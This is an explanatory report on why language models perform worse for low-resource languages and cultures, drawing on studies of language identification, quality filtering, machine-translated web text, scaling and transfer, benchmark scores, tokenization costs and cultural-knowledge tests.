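GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean, translated sentences, but 68.6 on the web text here. The two tests cover different languages, so the drop is only a rough measure of how much harder web text is. CLD2 leads partly because it leaves out many of the smaller languages that GlotLID covers.

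Language identification tools struggle with web text partly because so much of it is lists, names and fragments. In one of Common Crawl's examples, a tool labelled an English citation of a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. In another, headings from a French accommodation review were labelled Maltese. The tools also make mistakes because of their own training data, which for many small languages is almost entirely religious, often a Bible translation. One such tool, GlotLID, tends to pick out religious text when it sorts the web, so other writing in these languages, such as football reports, is probably more likely to be missed.

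Larger models don't yet solve the problem. On a mixture of test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 for 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but for African languages it scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better, but running any large chatbot over billions of pages would be expensive.

CommonLID used existing tools to select pages for the volunteers, because pages in languages such as Dagbani are too rare to find by reading the web at random. CommonLID acknowledges that the test therefore excludes text that no tool recognises, so the real losses may be greater than the scores suggest. Some volunteers at the project's annotation events could do little because the tools had found so few documents in their languages.

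Stricter language identification also has a drawback. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) found that combining several tools improved precision but substantially reduced coverage of low-resource languages. Developers therefore have to choose between a cleaner collection and a larger one, and both options are bad for a language with only a few thousand pages.

### What counts as good text

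Most of the web is of little use for training, so developers filter it. Some filters apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. Others are classifiers, which are programs trained on examples of "good" text, such as Wikipedia articles, to score each page by how closely it resembles them.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) investigated whose pages such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves, and extracted the owners' occupations, interests and locations. They then ran ten quality or English-language filters on a page from each site. For most filters, they compared the effects of removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring 10%.

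A website owner's field strongly affected whether their pages were kept. One classifier used pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site, as its examples of good text. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 31% of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 43% of game developers' pages. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality classifiers.

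Regional differences varied by filter. A set of simple rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One English detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages were bilingual, such as a hotel page with a description in both English and Korean. Others were entirely in English but contained local names that the detector classified as another language. Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

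Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its GDP. An earlier study they cite found that a copy of GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to text in high school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. The results are compatible, since the studies used different kinds of writing and one compared countries while the other compared communities. Together they make it hard to argue that quality filters simply remove text from poor countries. Lucy and colleagues' analysis of websites may also understate the losses, because they began with pages that a detector had already accepted as English and tested each filter alone, whereas developers usually apply several in turn.

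Many developers have since turned to classifiers, trained on a language model's ratings, to select "educational" text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a passage in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score enough to pass such a filter. These filters may therefore exclude a clear conversational explanation while keeping a dull encyclopaedic one.

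Filters can also fail in another language. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that two of three classifiers built for Arabic web text had high accuracy but an F1 of zero, because they did not correctly identify any good pages. If only 5% of pages are good, a classifier that rejects every page is still 95% accurate.

More recent results are encouraging. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes a filter tested in 35 languages that selected better training text than simple rules did. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that classifiers derived from English ones worked as well as those built for each language, without introducing a bias towards English. However, scores shifted for languages outside the training examples, so a developer who applies one cut-off to every language could still discard too much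 text in some of them. The cut-off needs to be checked for each language.

### How modest losses multiply

The following calculation uses invented figures to compare two communities of equal size, each with 1,000 stories, instructions and records worth keeping. One speaks a small language in a former colony, and the other speaks a major language in a rich country. Each percentage is the share that survives from the step before.

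| Step | Small language: share kept | Items left | Major language: share kept | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone writes or records it | 50% | 500 | 90% | 900 |
| They use the community's own language | 40% | 200 | 95% | 855 |
| It exists in digital form | 50% | 100 | 90% | 770 |
| It is on the public web | 50% | 50 | 80% | 616 |
| A crawler finds it | 60% | 30 | 80% | 492 |
| Software identifies the language correctly | 70% | 21 | 98% | 483 |
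| Quality filters keep it | 60% | 13 | 80% | 386 |

The small language never loses more than 60% of its items at one step, but it ends with 13 items while the larger language has 386, about thirty times as many. An audit of any single step would miss most of this gap, because the largest difference at one step is a factor of 2.4, when the larger language keeps 95% of its items and the small one keeps 40%.

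The table also gives a rough comparison of remedies. If crawling, identification and filtering worked as well for the small language as for the major one, the small language would end with 31 items instead of 13. If the first four steps matched instead and those three stayed as they are, it would end with 155. Real percentages would differ, and nobody has measured the whole chain for any language. Even so, developers can only improve how they handle material that has survived the early steps.

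### When machine translation becomes training data

Faulty machine translations can also end up in the training data for later systems. A developer trains a translation system on the little text available in a language, and the system produces faulty sentences, which a website owner or a well-meaning volunteer publishes. A crawler collects the pages, language identification software accepts them because most of the words look right, and the next system learns from them as if a speaker had written them.

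Thompson and colleagues looked for this material by matching sentences with their translations across the web. Their collection has 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from crawls between 2017 and 2020. Of these, 57.1% exist in three or more languages. That percentage covers only translated sentences. For large languages, the share of the whole web is much lower, because only 9.4% of English sentences, for example, had any translation.

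Judging by their quality, sentences that exist in many languages are mostly machine translations. Translations of sentences found in two languages averaged 74.5 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 68.3 for those found in eight or more. In the ten languages with the least text, the average translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages. They had to infer this because they lacked total sentence counts for the 36 smallest.

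The subject matter is poor as well. The researchers checked a sample of English sentences that also existed in many other languages, and most came from low-effort articles on topics such as how to be taken more seriously at work or what new boat owners should know. Publishers had probably translated them in bulk to earn advertising money. A model trained on such pages in a small language learns clumsy grammar and very little about the people who speak it.

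These crawls predate ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed a lot. Translation systems have improved, so new pages may contain fewer errors than those from 2018. Machine-translated pages are also cheaper to produce now, and translation tools cover more languages than the 90 in the study. So far, this problem has not affected languages without machine translation.

Errors in small Wikipedias matter especially in the loop. Developers commonly include Wikipedia text several times in their training data because they regard it as high quality, so any errors are repeated too. Eurac Research, citing a 2025 MIT report, says that non-speakers using translation tools had written much of the Greenlandic edition, with grammatical errors and meaningless words.

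On 12 September 2025, the Wikimedia Language Committee, which oversees the language editions, agreed to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. The one active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to keep deleting nonsense produced by machine translators and, later, by AI tools. The committee judged that the site risked harming the language and moved the remaining articles to an incubator for possible future use.

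Closing the site stops new errors from appearing there, but old copies remain in web archives. Because companies keep their training data closed, it is hard to tell how much damage those copies have done. Few Greenlandic speakers had wanted to write for the site, so rather than displacing human writing, machine translation filled pages that would otherwise have stayed empty.

### What companies pay for

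A company can pay people to write, record or label data that the web lacks. By 2023, venture capital investors had put US$32 billion into young companies in the training-data industry, according to the World Bank.

| Place | Share of start-ups, 2024 | Share of venture capital, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 56% |
| European Union | 21% | 15% |
| China | 6% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 2% |
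| India | 2% | 3% |
| Everywhere else | 23% | 6% |

Most of the start-ups in the last row are in other high-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries other than India have only 1% of the world total. The United States' share of investment is more than twice its share of the world economy, which is about a quarter.

The figures are an imperfect guide to whose data gets collected. The World Bank selected firms whose descriptions mentioned "data management", "data collection" or "data tracking", which would include many that have little to do with AI. An American firm can also pay for recordings in Swahili. But a firm's customers decide what it collects, and most customers with large budgets are in rich countries or China.

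Workers in India, Kenya and the Philippines do much of the data labelling because their wages are low. A Kenyan who marks pedestrians in photographs of German streets adds no information about Kenya to the dataset. Counting where labellers live would therefore make the industry look far more inclusive than its products are.

The World Bank blames part of the shortfall on market failures. Data is easy to reuse, its ownership is often unclear, and its value is hard to judge in advance. A company that pays for a dataset of medical conversations in Hausa bears the whole cost, while its competitors may also benefit. It will probably invest anyway if millions of wealthy customers speak the language.

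### Scarce material or developers' choices?

Both explanations are partly right, but their importance varies by language. For Greenlandic, the shortage starts in schools, in publishing and with the small number of people willing to write online, long before any developer is involved. The CommonLID volunteers who ran out of documents did so for a mixture of reasons, and nobody knows how much more text the tools had failed to recognise.

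Developers' choices matter more for languages with many speakers online. For example, developers lose pictures from South America when they keep only English captions. Hindi is another example. The World Bank estimates that 7.6% of the world's people speak Hindi and that the same share of YouTube videos are in Hindi, but Hindi is too rare among web addresses to get its own entry in the bank's chart. Hindi speakers produce plenty of material, but much of it is speech, and a developer who trains only on web pages will miss it. Using video raises problems of permission and access, because the platforms control the files.

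Burkert and colleagues credited post-training investment for the results in Korean and Arabic, which also weakens the argument that developers can only work with what the web provides. Still, developers can justify that spending much more easily for a language with a large, prosperous market than for one with 60,000 speakers.

Training data is scarce for some languages partly because of past decisions, mostly made by people other than AI developers. Colonial governments chose the language of schools and courts, and later governments chose whether to keep it. Developers today choose how to filter data and which recordings to buy. Better choices could quickly bring in a great deal of existing Hindi material. They would recover only a little in Greenlandic, and speakers would still have to write most of the text a model needs.

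## Does less data make a model worse for the people concerned?

Training pushes a model towards the lowest average error across all its examples. A group that supplies few of the examples has little influence on that average, so a model can perform badly for that group and still score well overall.

### How averages hide a small group

Suppose a developer is choosing between two rules for reading handwritten forms. Rule A misreads 5% of the majority's forms and 40% of a minority's. Rule B misreads 6% and 10%. If the minority fills in 1% of the forms, the average errors are

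Rule A: 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%

Rule B: 0.99 × 6% + 0.01 × 10% = 6.04%

If the minority fills in less than about 3.2% of the forms, training would produce rule A, which misreads four in ten of the minority's forms. Above that share, training would produce rule B. When the minority fills in 10% of the forms, for example, rule A misreads 8.5% of all forms and rule B misreads 6.4%.

The developer could also make rule B score better without collecting more forms, by leaving the minority's share at 1% but counting each of its forms slightly more than 3.3 times in the average.

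The example assumes that everyone gets the same rule. A large model could in effect apply rule A to the majority and rule B to the minority, if it can tell their forms apart and has enough parameters for both. It would then not have to do worse on one group to do better on the other, but it would still have to learn rule B, and a handful of examples may not be enough.

### How error falls as data grows

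For language models, researchers usually track the loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better. Experiments show that loss falls in a fairly regular way:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments.

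If β is 0.3, ten times as much text halves the last term. Adding 90 million tokens would therefore halve it for a language that starts with 10 million, but would barely change it for one that starts with 10 billion.

Most research on this formula used English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) tested many more languages in 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Among models trained on a single language, the curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were nearly parallel, so extra text and parameters bring similar returns in all six, although the languages have very different grammars and four scripts.

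The Hindi and Swahili curves flatten out towards the end because the text ran out. Each language had less than 0.3% as many tokens as English, so a long training run had to repeat the same passages many times. Longpre and colleagues estimate the value of repeated text as

effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where U is the number of different tokens available, D is the number the model reads in total, and λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, reading a text twice is worth 1.8 times as much as reading it once, and reading it five times is worth 2.7 times as much. No amount of repetition is worth more than 3 times. Giving the minority's forms extra weight runs into a similar limit, because it makes the model pay more attention to the same few examples.

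### How languages help each other

Transfer from other languages can make up for some of the missing text. A model trained on Spanish has already learned much that is useful for Catalan, including shared words and facts about the world. The ATLAS formula therefore counts a fraction of the text in other languages towards each language's total. If a Spanish token were worth a fifth of a Catalan one, 10 billion Spanish tokens would count as 2 billion Catalan tokens.

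To measure transfer, the researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages. They counted how many tokens each bilingual model needed to reach the same loss as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If it needed 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the second language had made no difference and the score was 0. A model that needed 63 billion would score +0.5, and one that needed 105 billion would score −0.5.

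They measured 80 of 1,444 language pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training results. Related languages such as Indonesian and Malay, or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, which helps explain how a model trained mostly on English can do reasonably well in languages that made up much less of its training data.

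On average, though, a second language did more harm than good at this model size, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Help was also often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was a poor predictor of how much B helped A. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language in the comparison.

Transfer between languages helps most when a language has a close relative with a lot of text online. A model can apply what it learns from Spanish to Catalan, but Yoruba and Igbo, two of Nigeria's main languages, have no such relative.

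The equal split probably understates how much other languages help when text is very scarce, because the alternative is training repeatedly on the same few pages. Another experiment in the same study supports this. Adapting a model already trained on many languages worked better than starting from scratch until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A small team working on a low-resource language will rarely train for that long, so it should normally start from a multilingual model.

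### How languages compete for capacity

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and every new language needs some of them. Researchers call the resulting decline the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues estimated its size by adding the number of languages, K, to the formula for loss:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and D is now the amount of text per language. The researchers estimated φ at 0.11, so a model needs more parameters to cover more languages. They estimated ψ at −0.04, so it needs slightly less text in each language because text in the others helps.

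A developer who wants a model to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of the existing ones would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation, so each additional language would require roughly as much as each earlier one did.

These figures weaken the argument that serving small languages must make a model worse in English. But the calculation assumes that every language has the same amount of text, and it leaves out repetition. Nobody could collect two thirds as much Greenlandic text as English. For such languages, too little text is a much bigger obstacle than too few parameters, especially in the leading models, which are far larger than any in the study.

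*ATLAS* also measured how well models predict text, which is only indirectly related to whether they give useful answers. It shows that more text in a language improves prediction in that language, but it can't show how much a farmer or a student would notice the difference.

### Removing captions that are not in English

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with images that comes closer to practical use. They trained versions of SigLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. SigLIP identifies a picture by comparing it with a list of possible labels and picking the closest one.

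One version learned only from pictures with English captions, as is common among developers. Another used captions in every language. A third used the same pictures as the second, but with all captions machine-translated into English. Each version trained on 10 billion picture-caption pairs, and the researchers trained three copies of each to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

| Test | English captions only | Captions in all languages | All captions, translated into English |
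|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects in six world regions | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, mostly Western pictures | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The model trained on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. It had also learned less about what places look like. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 25 examples from each country to identify where photographs of everyday objects were taken. It was right 23% of the time using the English-only model's image features and 37% of the time using those of the model trained on all languages.

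Only the training data differed between the versions, so the data must have caused these changes. The lower score on ImageNet fits the handwriting example. Because the length of training was fixed, each picture with a non-English caption replaced one with an English caption, so Western pictures counted for less in the average.

The effect was modest compared with the gap between rich and poor. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from households with monthly incomes below $200 and 62.4% of items from the richest group. Using the translated captions narrowed this gap by about a sixth, from 32.5 points to 27.4. Much of the remaining gap may exist because few people post photographs of poor homes, or because the labels came from ImageNet, whose categories may suit richer homes better.

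Accuracy rose on the concepts from Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese speakers but hardly changed on those from Tamil and Swahili speakers.

Developers can avoid most of the trade-off by changing the order of training. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the translated captions for the first five sixths of training and on English captions for the last sixth. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only version, and still recognised 45.9% of the landmarks, two percentage points more than that version.

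### How current models score by language

The best models now do almost as well in several low-resource languages as in English, at least on multiple-choice questions. The usual test is Global-MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, gives each model's score as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 is the company's leading public model as of December 2026, and Haiku 5.5 is a smaller, cheaper one.

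| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 87.0% |

Percentages this close to 100 can make the gap look smaller than it is. If Fable 5.2 answered 95% of the questions correctly in English, its Yoruba score would be 93.6%. It would then make 6.4 mistakes per hundred questions in Yoruba, over a quarter more than the 5 it would make in English. A 95% English score is plausible, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0% across all 42 languages. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, it would make more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English.

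The guide lists only 15 of the test's languages and leaves out Igbo and Chichewa, on which an earlier Claude model scored lowest. The most detailed comparison for these languages is from early 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside models from Google and OpenAI.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| 15 high-resource languages, average | 91.0% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
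| 14 mid-resource languages, average | 90.2% | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| 12 low-resource languages, average | 83.8% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Swahili | 87.0% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Amharic | 86.7% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Hausa | 84.1% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Igbo | 76.7% | 88.1% | 85.3% |

Scores rise with the amount of data, but the gains shrink as the data grows. For all three models, scores drop by less than one point from high-resource to mid-resource languages, and by three to seven points from mid-resource to low-resource languages. The formula for loss would lead us to expect this, because the first few billion tokens add much more than the last few. These models are several generations old, so their scores are best read as evidence about causes.

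Hindi had already caught up with English by then. On a separate test, which covers ten Indian languages and English and includes questions about local culture, all five models Anthropic compared did slightly better in Hindi than in English. Sonnet 4.6's largest gap on that test was in Malayalam, where it scored 4.7 points lower than in English.

The gaps were much larger a few years ago. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports how models scored on easy school science questions translated into five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, answered 80.3% correctly in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 27.3% in Yoruba. Guessing would have scored about 25%. The model scored 6.1% in Amharic, presumably because many of its replies were not valid answers. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 42.7% in Amharic and 58.5% in Hausa.

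Many users will see larger gaps than those in the recent scores. Anthropic ran its models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. Without this reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's average on Global-MMLU was about 7 points lower. People in poorer countries are more likely to rely on free or cheap services, which often run smaller models with less reasoning.

### Writing in a low-resource language

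Translation tests show much larger differences than multiple-choice tests, and writing a good sentence is harder than choosing the right answer from a list. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested models on translation from English into two West African languages: Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has 2.3 million, mainly in Benin. Three evaluators for each language rated 50 translated sentences from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them.

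| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

The Hausa translations ranged from acceptable to good, but the Fongbe ones were essentially unusable, with two of the three models scoring barely above the minimum. Translation quality can therefore differ widely between languages that are both labelled "low-resource". All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

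Adjovi and colleagues attribute the difference in translation quality mainly to how little Fongbe the models had seen, though they had no access to the models' training data. The collections they used for testing seem not to fit this explanation, because they were close in size, with 992,266 pairs of matching sentences for English and Hausa and 915,489 for English and Fongbe. But software had gathered the pairs from the web, and many of the Fongbe ones were bad. In a sample of 50, about a third were religious, some were corrupted, and one "Fongbe" sentence was Chinese written in Latin letters. The researchers also cite a much lower estimate of about 47,000 existing pairs.

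Fongbe is also hard to write. It has three tones, which writers must mark with accents because a change of tone can turn "build" into "neck". Few Fongbe speakers learned to write it at school. The Fongbe evaluators rated their own writing at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the Hausa evaluators, so they may have judged the written translations less reliably. As with Greenlandic, the lack of schooling in the language helps explain the lack of data.

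The language's difficulty seems to be only part of the explanation, because Gemini was the best of the three models in Fongbe and the worst in Hausa. If difficulty were the only factor, the same model should have led in both. The developers probably used different training data, or used it differently.

### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Before a language model reads a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers typically build the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pairs in a sample of text. Common English words end up as one token each, but words in a script that is rare in the sample stay in small pieces because the script gets few merges.

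The Amharic greeting "selam" has three letters in Ethiopic script, each stored as three bytes. A tokenizer that had learned no merges for the script would need nine tokens for it, whereas the English "hello" usually needs one. Users pay by the token, so the Amharic speaker pays more and waits longer for an answer. Long Amharic documents are also more likely to exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once.

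Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) compared translations of the same sentences with 17 tokenizers and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Even with no learned vocabulary and every byte counted as one token, some languages needed more than four times as many as others, partly because computers store Latin letters in fewer bytes than most other scripts.

The difference now depends heavily on the company. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, averages 1.19 characters of Tamil per token, while Google's Gemini averages 4.24. A Tamil text of 1,000 characters therefore takes about 840 tokens in Claude and 236 in Gemini. This gap results from how each company built its vocabulary, since the language and script are the same in both cases.

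A model can answer well in a language even if its tokenizer handles that language inefficiently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used far more tokens in Tamil than in English, but on the test of Indian languages it scored 86.7% in Tamil and 90.1% in English, a gap of 3.4 points. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points.

### Speech and the work left to users

Spoken language adds the problem of accents. A speech recogniser trained mostly on American voices may mishear a Nigerian speaking fluent English, so more American recordings won't necessarily help. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) cites a collection of more than 67,000 audio clips from thirteen African countries, which showed that recognisers did badly on African-accented English unless developers had adapted them to it.

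One study surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about what they do when AI systems don't suit them. It uses the term "alignment debt" for the extra effort that falls on users, such as rephrasing a question, avoiding a dialect or checking an answer elsewhere. The researchers were able to classify the complaints of 385 respondents.

| Type of problem | Examples | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
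| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstood accent or language, lack of cultural awareness | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Weak signal, slow loading | 43.1% |
| Reliability of answers | Wrong answers, no sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Difficulty writing prompts | 14.0% |

The most common language complaint, from 29.0% of users, was that the system misunderstood their accent or language. Another 21.2% complained of a lack of cultural awareness, which may persist even when a model's grammar is perfect.

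Most users checked the systems' answers. Among those who complained about unreliable answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. People with connection problems checked slightly less often than those without, though this difference could be due to chance. Oyemike and colleagues suggest that looking something up uses the same weak connection that caused the trouble.

The survey probably missed the people with the most serious problems. It recruited participants online, in English and French, so a Hausa speaker who knows little English could hardly have taken part. Of the participants, 95% were under 35 and about 85% had at least some higher education.

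The study also had no comparison group in a richer country. Americans complain about wrong answers and missing sources too, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the extra work is specific to Kenya and Nigeria. The survey is better evidence of what using these systems is like than of what causes the complaints. A weak phone signal has nothing to do with training data, and the survey can't separate the effect of training data on the other complaints from the effect of design choices.

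### Other explanations for the gap

Languages with little data differ from English in other ways that could also lower a model's scores, most obviously in script. But script can't be the main reason that scores in Igbo and Yoruba were so low, because both are written in Latin letters. In the early 2026 comparison, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 87.7% in the low-resource languages with non-Latin scripts (Amharic, Kyrgyz, Sinhala and Nepali) and 81.9% in the eight with Latin scripts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro also scored higher in the non-Latin group, but only by about two points. Script may still matter, since *ATLAS* found that training on one language helps a model more with another when the two share a script.

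Grammar is harder to rule out as a cause. The near-parallel curves in *ATLAS* show that more text helps at a similar rate in very different languages, but a model could still do worse in one language than in another with the same amount of text. The curves also cover only six languages, none of which marks tones with accents as Fongbe does.

Comparing models within one language avoids both problems. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.7% of the Igbo questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 88.1%, while in English they were only 1.5 points apart. The script, grammar and questions were the same for both models, so most of the difference must come from how the companies built and ran them, including their training data, post-training and how much reasoning each model did before answering.

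Bad translations could also lower scores by making questions impossible to answer reliably, but Fable 5.2's results put a rough limit on this effect. It achieved 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, so faulty translation can't have spoiled many of the questions. Sonnet 4.6 achieved only about 86% of its English score on the same Yoruba test, so most of its gap must have had another cause.

The argument is weaker if Fable 5.2 was trained on the questions. The English originals have been public since 2020, and a model may produce a memorised answer even when the translation is clumsy. High scores could then overstate how well it handles Yoruba. The Fongbe results don't have this weakness, because the evaluators read the translations themselves.

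A language with little text usually also has few paid annotators, few good tests and few wealthy customers. Comparing finished models can't separate the effects of these disadvantages. The experiments with captions and training mixes are therefore important, even though they used small models, because they show that changing the data is enough to change the results.

For the largest models, each language's share of the training data is unknown. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored close to chance on easy questions in Yoruba, while Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on harder ones. More Yoruba text, larger models, better transfer from English, longer reasoning and paid post-training could all have contributed to the improvement.

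## What do models get wrong about cultures they have seen little of?

A model can write well in a language and still be wrong about what its speakers eat, how they celebrate or what they consider rude. Exam scores can miss these errors. Claude Fable 5.2 answers exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but most of those questions have the same answer in Lagos as in London.

### Speaking a language and knowing its speakers

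The difference is easiest to see when two places share a language. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Native speakers wrote the questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Usually five people from each place answered them, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. GPT-4, the best model, scored 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when answering in Korean. The researchers reviewed a sample of its mistakes and found that most of the wrong answers about North Korea described life in South Korea.

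Other mistakes were stereotypes. GPT-4 often gave the same answer to different food questions about West Java, in Indonesia: "seblak", a famous local dish. The reviewers judged 48% of the Ethiopian answers they checked to be stereotypical. The image generator that drew mostly battered Indian cars made a similar mistake.

On average, the models scored 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Part of this gap is due to language rather than cultural knowledge, because models of that time were weak in Amharic and did better on Ethiopia when asked in English.

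A larger version of the test makes it easier to separate them. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and place. The table gives some of the scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Place | Local language | Score in that language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
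| Singapore | Tamil | 65.2% | 85.2% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

When asked in Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 27 points lower on questions about Sri Lanka than on questions about Singapore. The gap was even wider in English, so weak Tamil can't explain it. For Ireland, language seems to be the larger problem, since the model answered many more questions correctly in English than in Irish.

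An answer counts as correct only if it matches the wording of a local answer, after some tidying of accents and word endings, so a correct reply in an unexpected spelling is marked wrong. This may lower the Moroccan score, because people spell dialect words in different ways. It is less likely to explain why Morocco also scored lowest of the six in English.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models on the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The models often recalled facts about a country better in English than in its own main language. The researchers took their lists of wars, leaders and places from English Wikipedia, which may have favoured English.

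### Everyday norms in 90 societies

People seldom write down the rules of everyday behaviour, so a model may have little text from which to learn them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with the results of a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and kissing, in each of 10 situations, such as at a party or in a restaurant, on a scale from −2.5 ("extremely inappropriate") to +2.5 ("extremely appropriate"). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in every society for all 150 combinations.

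They measured both how far apart the models placed the societies and whether the models correctly identified which were stricter. Suppose three societies rate kissing in a park at −1.5, 0 and +1.5. A model that estimates −0.7, 0 and +0.7 gets the pattern exactly right, with a correlation of 1, but its estimates are spread only 47% as widely as the real ratings. A model that estimates +1.5, 0 and −1.5 has the right spread but reverses the pattern, with a correlation of −1.

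| Model | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation between societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models underestimated how much societies differ and were poor at identifying the stricter ones. Because the survey averages contain some random error, even perfect estimates would have correlated with them at only about 0.90, but the models' estimates were far below that.

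The models were much better at predicting which of the 150 combinations people within a single society would find more acceptable. Within a society, their ratings were also more spread out than the respondents' ratings, so a general tendency to choose middling numbers can't explain why they made the societies look so similar.

The models were most accurate about differences in attitudes to kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlations for these were 0.62 and 0.58, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in attitudes to vulgar behaviour. This would fit the explanation that models do worse where less has been written, but it is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

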